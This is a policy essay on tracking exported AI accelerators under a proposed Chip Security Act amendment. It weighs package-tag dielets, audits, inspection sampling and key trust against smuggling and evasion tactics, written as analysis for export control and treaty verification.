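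Representative Bill Huizenga, who led the legislation, offered a full text in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted an exported chip. It lists on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and response-time checks through software or firmware, and Commerce may accept other mechanisms. The final text could differ, but Eastland reports that the negotiators made few changes.

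The amendment does not mention package tags. Its definition includes hardware and physical mechanisms, so Commerce could accept a tag as part of an audit. But one clause states that nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware. This clause might not apply to a tag that proves identity, since that is arguably not a location check. It does show a preference for methods that do not alter the hardware.

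A tag would have a better chance in the amendment's later stage. Two years after the law takes effect, Commerce has to assess stronger mechanisms, including the likely cost of defeating them at scale. It then has up to two more years to require them, so even if Commerce chose a tag, the first tagged exports might not come until four years after the law takes effect.

Eastland reports that shortly before NVIDIA's chief executive testified to a Senate committee in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A SHIELD dielet would not do this, because it cannot report its position. The methods in the amendment can determine a chip's position without a tag in the usual sense.

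The chip industry has objected even to these methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

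### The case for tagging at packaging

A supporter of package tags could point out that software checks depend on the holder, who has to install the program and keep the machine online. A tag added at packaging would be there whether the holder liked it or not. For a register built on such tags to give a reliable account of the world's accelerators, six things would have to be true:

1. Few firms package advanced accelerators.
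2. All of those firms would comply.
3. They would enrol every unit they packaged.
4. Each tag would stay bound to its die.
5. Inspectors would get access to the accelerators.
6. All parties would trust the keys and the server.

If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 53 percent. However, an export rule could still work with gaps in the register, since registering most chips would make smuggling riskier and more expensive. Gaps matter more in an agreement between rival countries to limit their AI computing, because the unregistered chips could all be in one secret data centre.

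### Few packagers, and whether they would comply

An accelerator's dies are of little use until a plant connects them on an interposer, and few plants can do this for the largest designs. TSMC packages NVIDIA's leading GPUs. TrendForce reported yields above 98 percent for TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages, and a newcomer would struggle to match them. A rule that applied to TSMC and a few other companies would probably cover most advanced accelerators sold outside China.

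But other packagers compete for advanced packaging work. Intel has its own method, and contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor also do this work. Chinese companies package Huawei's accelerators in China, where a US rule has little force. Counting chips at packagers therefore helps with smuggled NVIDIA chips but reveals little about the computing power that China builds for itself.

The US government could get chip designers to comply more easily than packagers. TSMC would probably fit a tag if NVIDIA ordered one, and the government has leverage over NVIDIA because NVIDIA's advanced chips need export licences. Under current law, there is no presumption that Commerce will approve an application, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga's amendment takes the same approach by exempting companies that only fabricate chips for others. A legal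 requirement would also remove SHIELD's problem of who should pay, since every exporter would face the same cost.

That leverage does not extend to companies with no US exports or technology to lose. The amendment also lets Commerce waive its requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and other export-control powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips not subject to those requirements. If Chinese accelerators sold well abroad without tags, American companies would have a strong argument for dropping their own. An international agreement would need similar rules for Chinese packagers and someone to check compliance.

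### Enrolling every unit

A packaging plant already counts its accelerators carefully because they are so valuable. An auditor could compare the number of dies that enter the plant with the number of tags that leave it. Suppose the plant receives two million good compute dies, two for each accelerator, and reports that 98 percent of its packages work. It should have enrolled 980,000 accelerators and be able to show the auditor 20,000 failed packages.

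The plant could hide working accelerators by reporting them as failed packages. If 99 percent actually worked and the auditor did not examine the scrap, 10,000 good accelerators could leave the plant with no tag and no entry on the register, enough for 138 racks like the one in Shanghai. To prevent this, the auditor would need to inspect the scrap, count its dies and watch them being destroyed, and get honest figures from the factory that made the dies.

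Even perfect enrolment would start too late to cover accelerators already in use. The government could ask holders to bring them in for tagging, but anyone who had bought them illegally would be unlikely to volunteer. Huizenga's amendment also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a register based on it would omit the American chips covered by any agreement with China.

An inspector has to find an accelerator to notice that it has no tag. At a declared site, every chip should match an entry on the register, so an untagged one is immediately suspicious. Tags don't help inspectors find untagged accelerators at sites they don't know about. The register can show that a known accelerator is missing, but it has no entry for one that nobody enrolled.

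Finding hidden chips takes other evidence, such as loan documents, electricity bills or informants. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from export violations, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee at a secret data centre could reveal chips with or without tags, but tags would help investigators prove where the chips came from.

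### Keeping the tag with the die

SHIELD's designers had in mind a buyer who wants an accurate result. That buyer holds the probe in the right place, uses a phone that has not been tampered with and sets aside any part that fails. The holder of an illegally resold accelerator wants the check to give the wrong result, and has the chip to himself for months or years in which he can practise defeating it.

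In the Shanghai case, binding each tag to its die would not have prevented the resale, because the whole rack could move with its tags intact. It would have mattered when an inspector visited the Malaysian customer. Without binding, the customer could move the dielet from each package into a dummy, send the dies to China and show the inspector 72 dummies that would pass authentication.

SHIELD's fragile silicon would be a better defence here than against ordinary counterfeiting. A counterfeiter who breaks a dielet can try again with one from another cheap chip. The Malaysian customer would need 72 particular identities, with only one dielet for each. If 5 percent of attempts succeeded, he would end up with about four working tags and 68 broken ones.

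He could still say that the tags had broken by accident. If 1 percent of tags fail by accident, a site with 10,000 accelerators will have about 100 dead ones, and an inspector who accepted them all without question could overlook a rack's worth of missing chips. Another 68 dead tags would look odd, but they would not prove which chips were missing. The inspector could settle the matter by switching on each accelerator with a dead tag and asking for attestation, which a dummy could not provide, but that check would rely on the key in the compute die rather than on the tag.

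The customer might also leave the dielets in the accelerators and relay the inspector's challenges to them. A radio circuit hidden in each dummy could forward the challenge over the internet to a reader in Shanghai, which would pass it to the real dielet and send back the answer. The check could pass even if the inspector brought a trusted reader. The relay would add at least 25 milliseconds to an exchange that normally takes about 23, so a reader that timed the radio exchange might detect it. SRI's checks took one to two seconds, so the delay might go undetected if a server timed only the whole check.

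A security chiplet wired to the compute die would make both tricks harder if the inspector could switch the accelerator on. The inspector could also give the accelerator a calculation too large for a dummy to finish in time.

### Getting inspectors to the chips

Export rules give a government some power to demand access, because it can make inspections a condition of the licence. Huizenga's amendment includes audits among its mechanisms. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are still there. Inspectors do not have to check every accelerator.

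Suppose the Malaysian customer had 10,000 registered accelerators and had sent 72 to Shanghai. An inspector picks 300 entries at random from the register and asks to see those chips. Each missing chip has a 3 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 0.03)^72 ≈ 0.89

At five minutes per chip, checking a sample of 300 would take 25 hours, instead of 833 hours for all 10,000 or so. Unforgeable identities make the sample meaningful because the customer cannot relabel one accelerator and show it twice. Attestation could also identify chips in running machines, so dielets would matter mainly for machines that are switched off.

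The calculation fails if the customer has time to prepare. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a holder could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on any. With a month's notice, the customer might bring the rack back from Shanghai, and all 72 of its tags would then authenticate correctly.

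Commerce would be short of staff too. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add work for ten employees at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, costing $12 million up to 2031. The duties it lists include writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but not inspections. Commerce could let companies hire their own auditors, but auditors paid by the companies they check have a reason to be less thorough.

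None of this would give an inspector access to the building in Shanghai, because an export licence binds the original customer and the forbidden buyer has signed nothing. In practice, the register would show that the chips had left Malaysia, and investigators would have to work out where they had gone.

### Trusting the keys and the server

For a US export rule, only the US government has to trust the register. It could run the server or supervise NVIDIA's, and it would not matter if the holder of a smuggled rack disputed the result. Commerce would also need to keep the register up to date. Huizenga's amendment allows the department to record the location and current user of each exported chip but does not require it to. Rehman argues that recording this should be compulsory, partly because the record could later help verify a treaty.

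Both sides of a treaty would need to trust the record. SHIELD's server holds a copy of every dielet's key, so whoever runs it can produce valid answers for chips that are somewhere else or do not exist. If either the United States or China ran the server, the other could suspect it of inventing violations. Public-key signatures would remove the need for the server to hold these keys, but each side would still need to know that nobody had kept copies of the private keys when the tags were made.

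Chinese authorities have accused NVIDIA of building backdoors into its chips, which the company denies, according to Briefly. They might also object to a new American circuit inside the package. A dielet has one advantage over a key in the compute die: it has no wires to the accelerator, so it cannot read the accelerator's data or switch it off. An inspector with a microscope could confirm that the wires are absent. Each government could supply its own dielet and run its own server, so that neither had to rely on the other's keys. But officials from both sides would have to be at the packaging plant to see the two tags go into the same accelerator.
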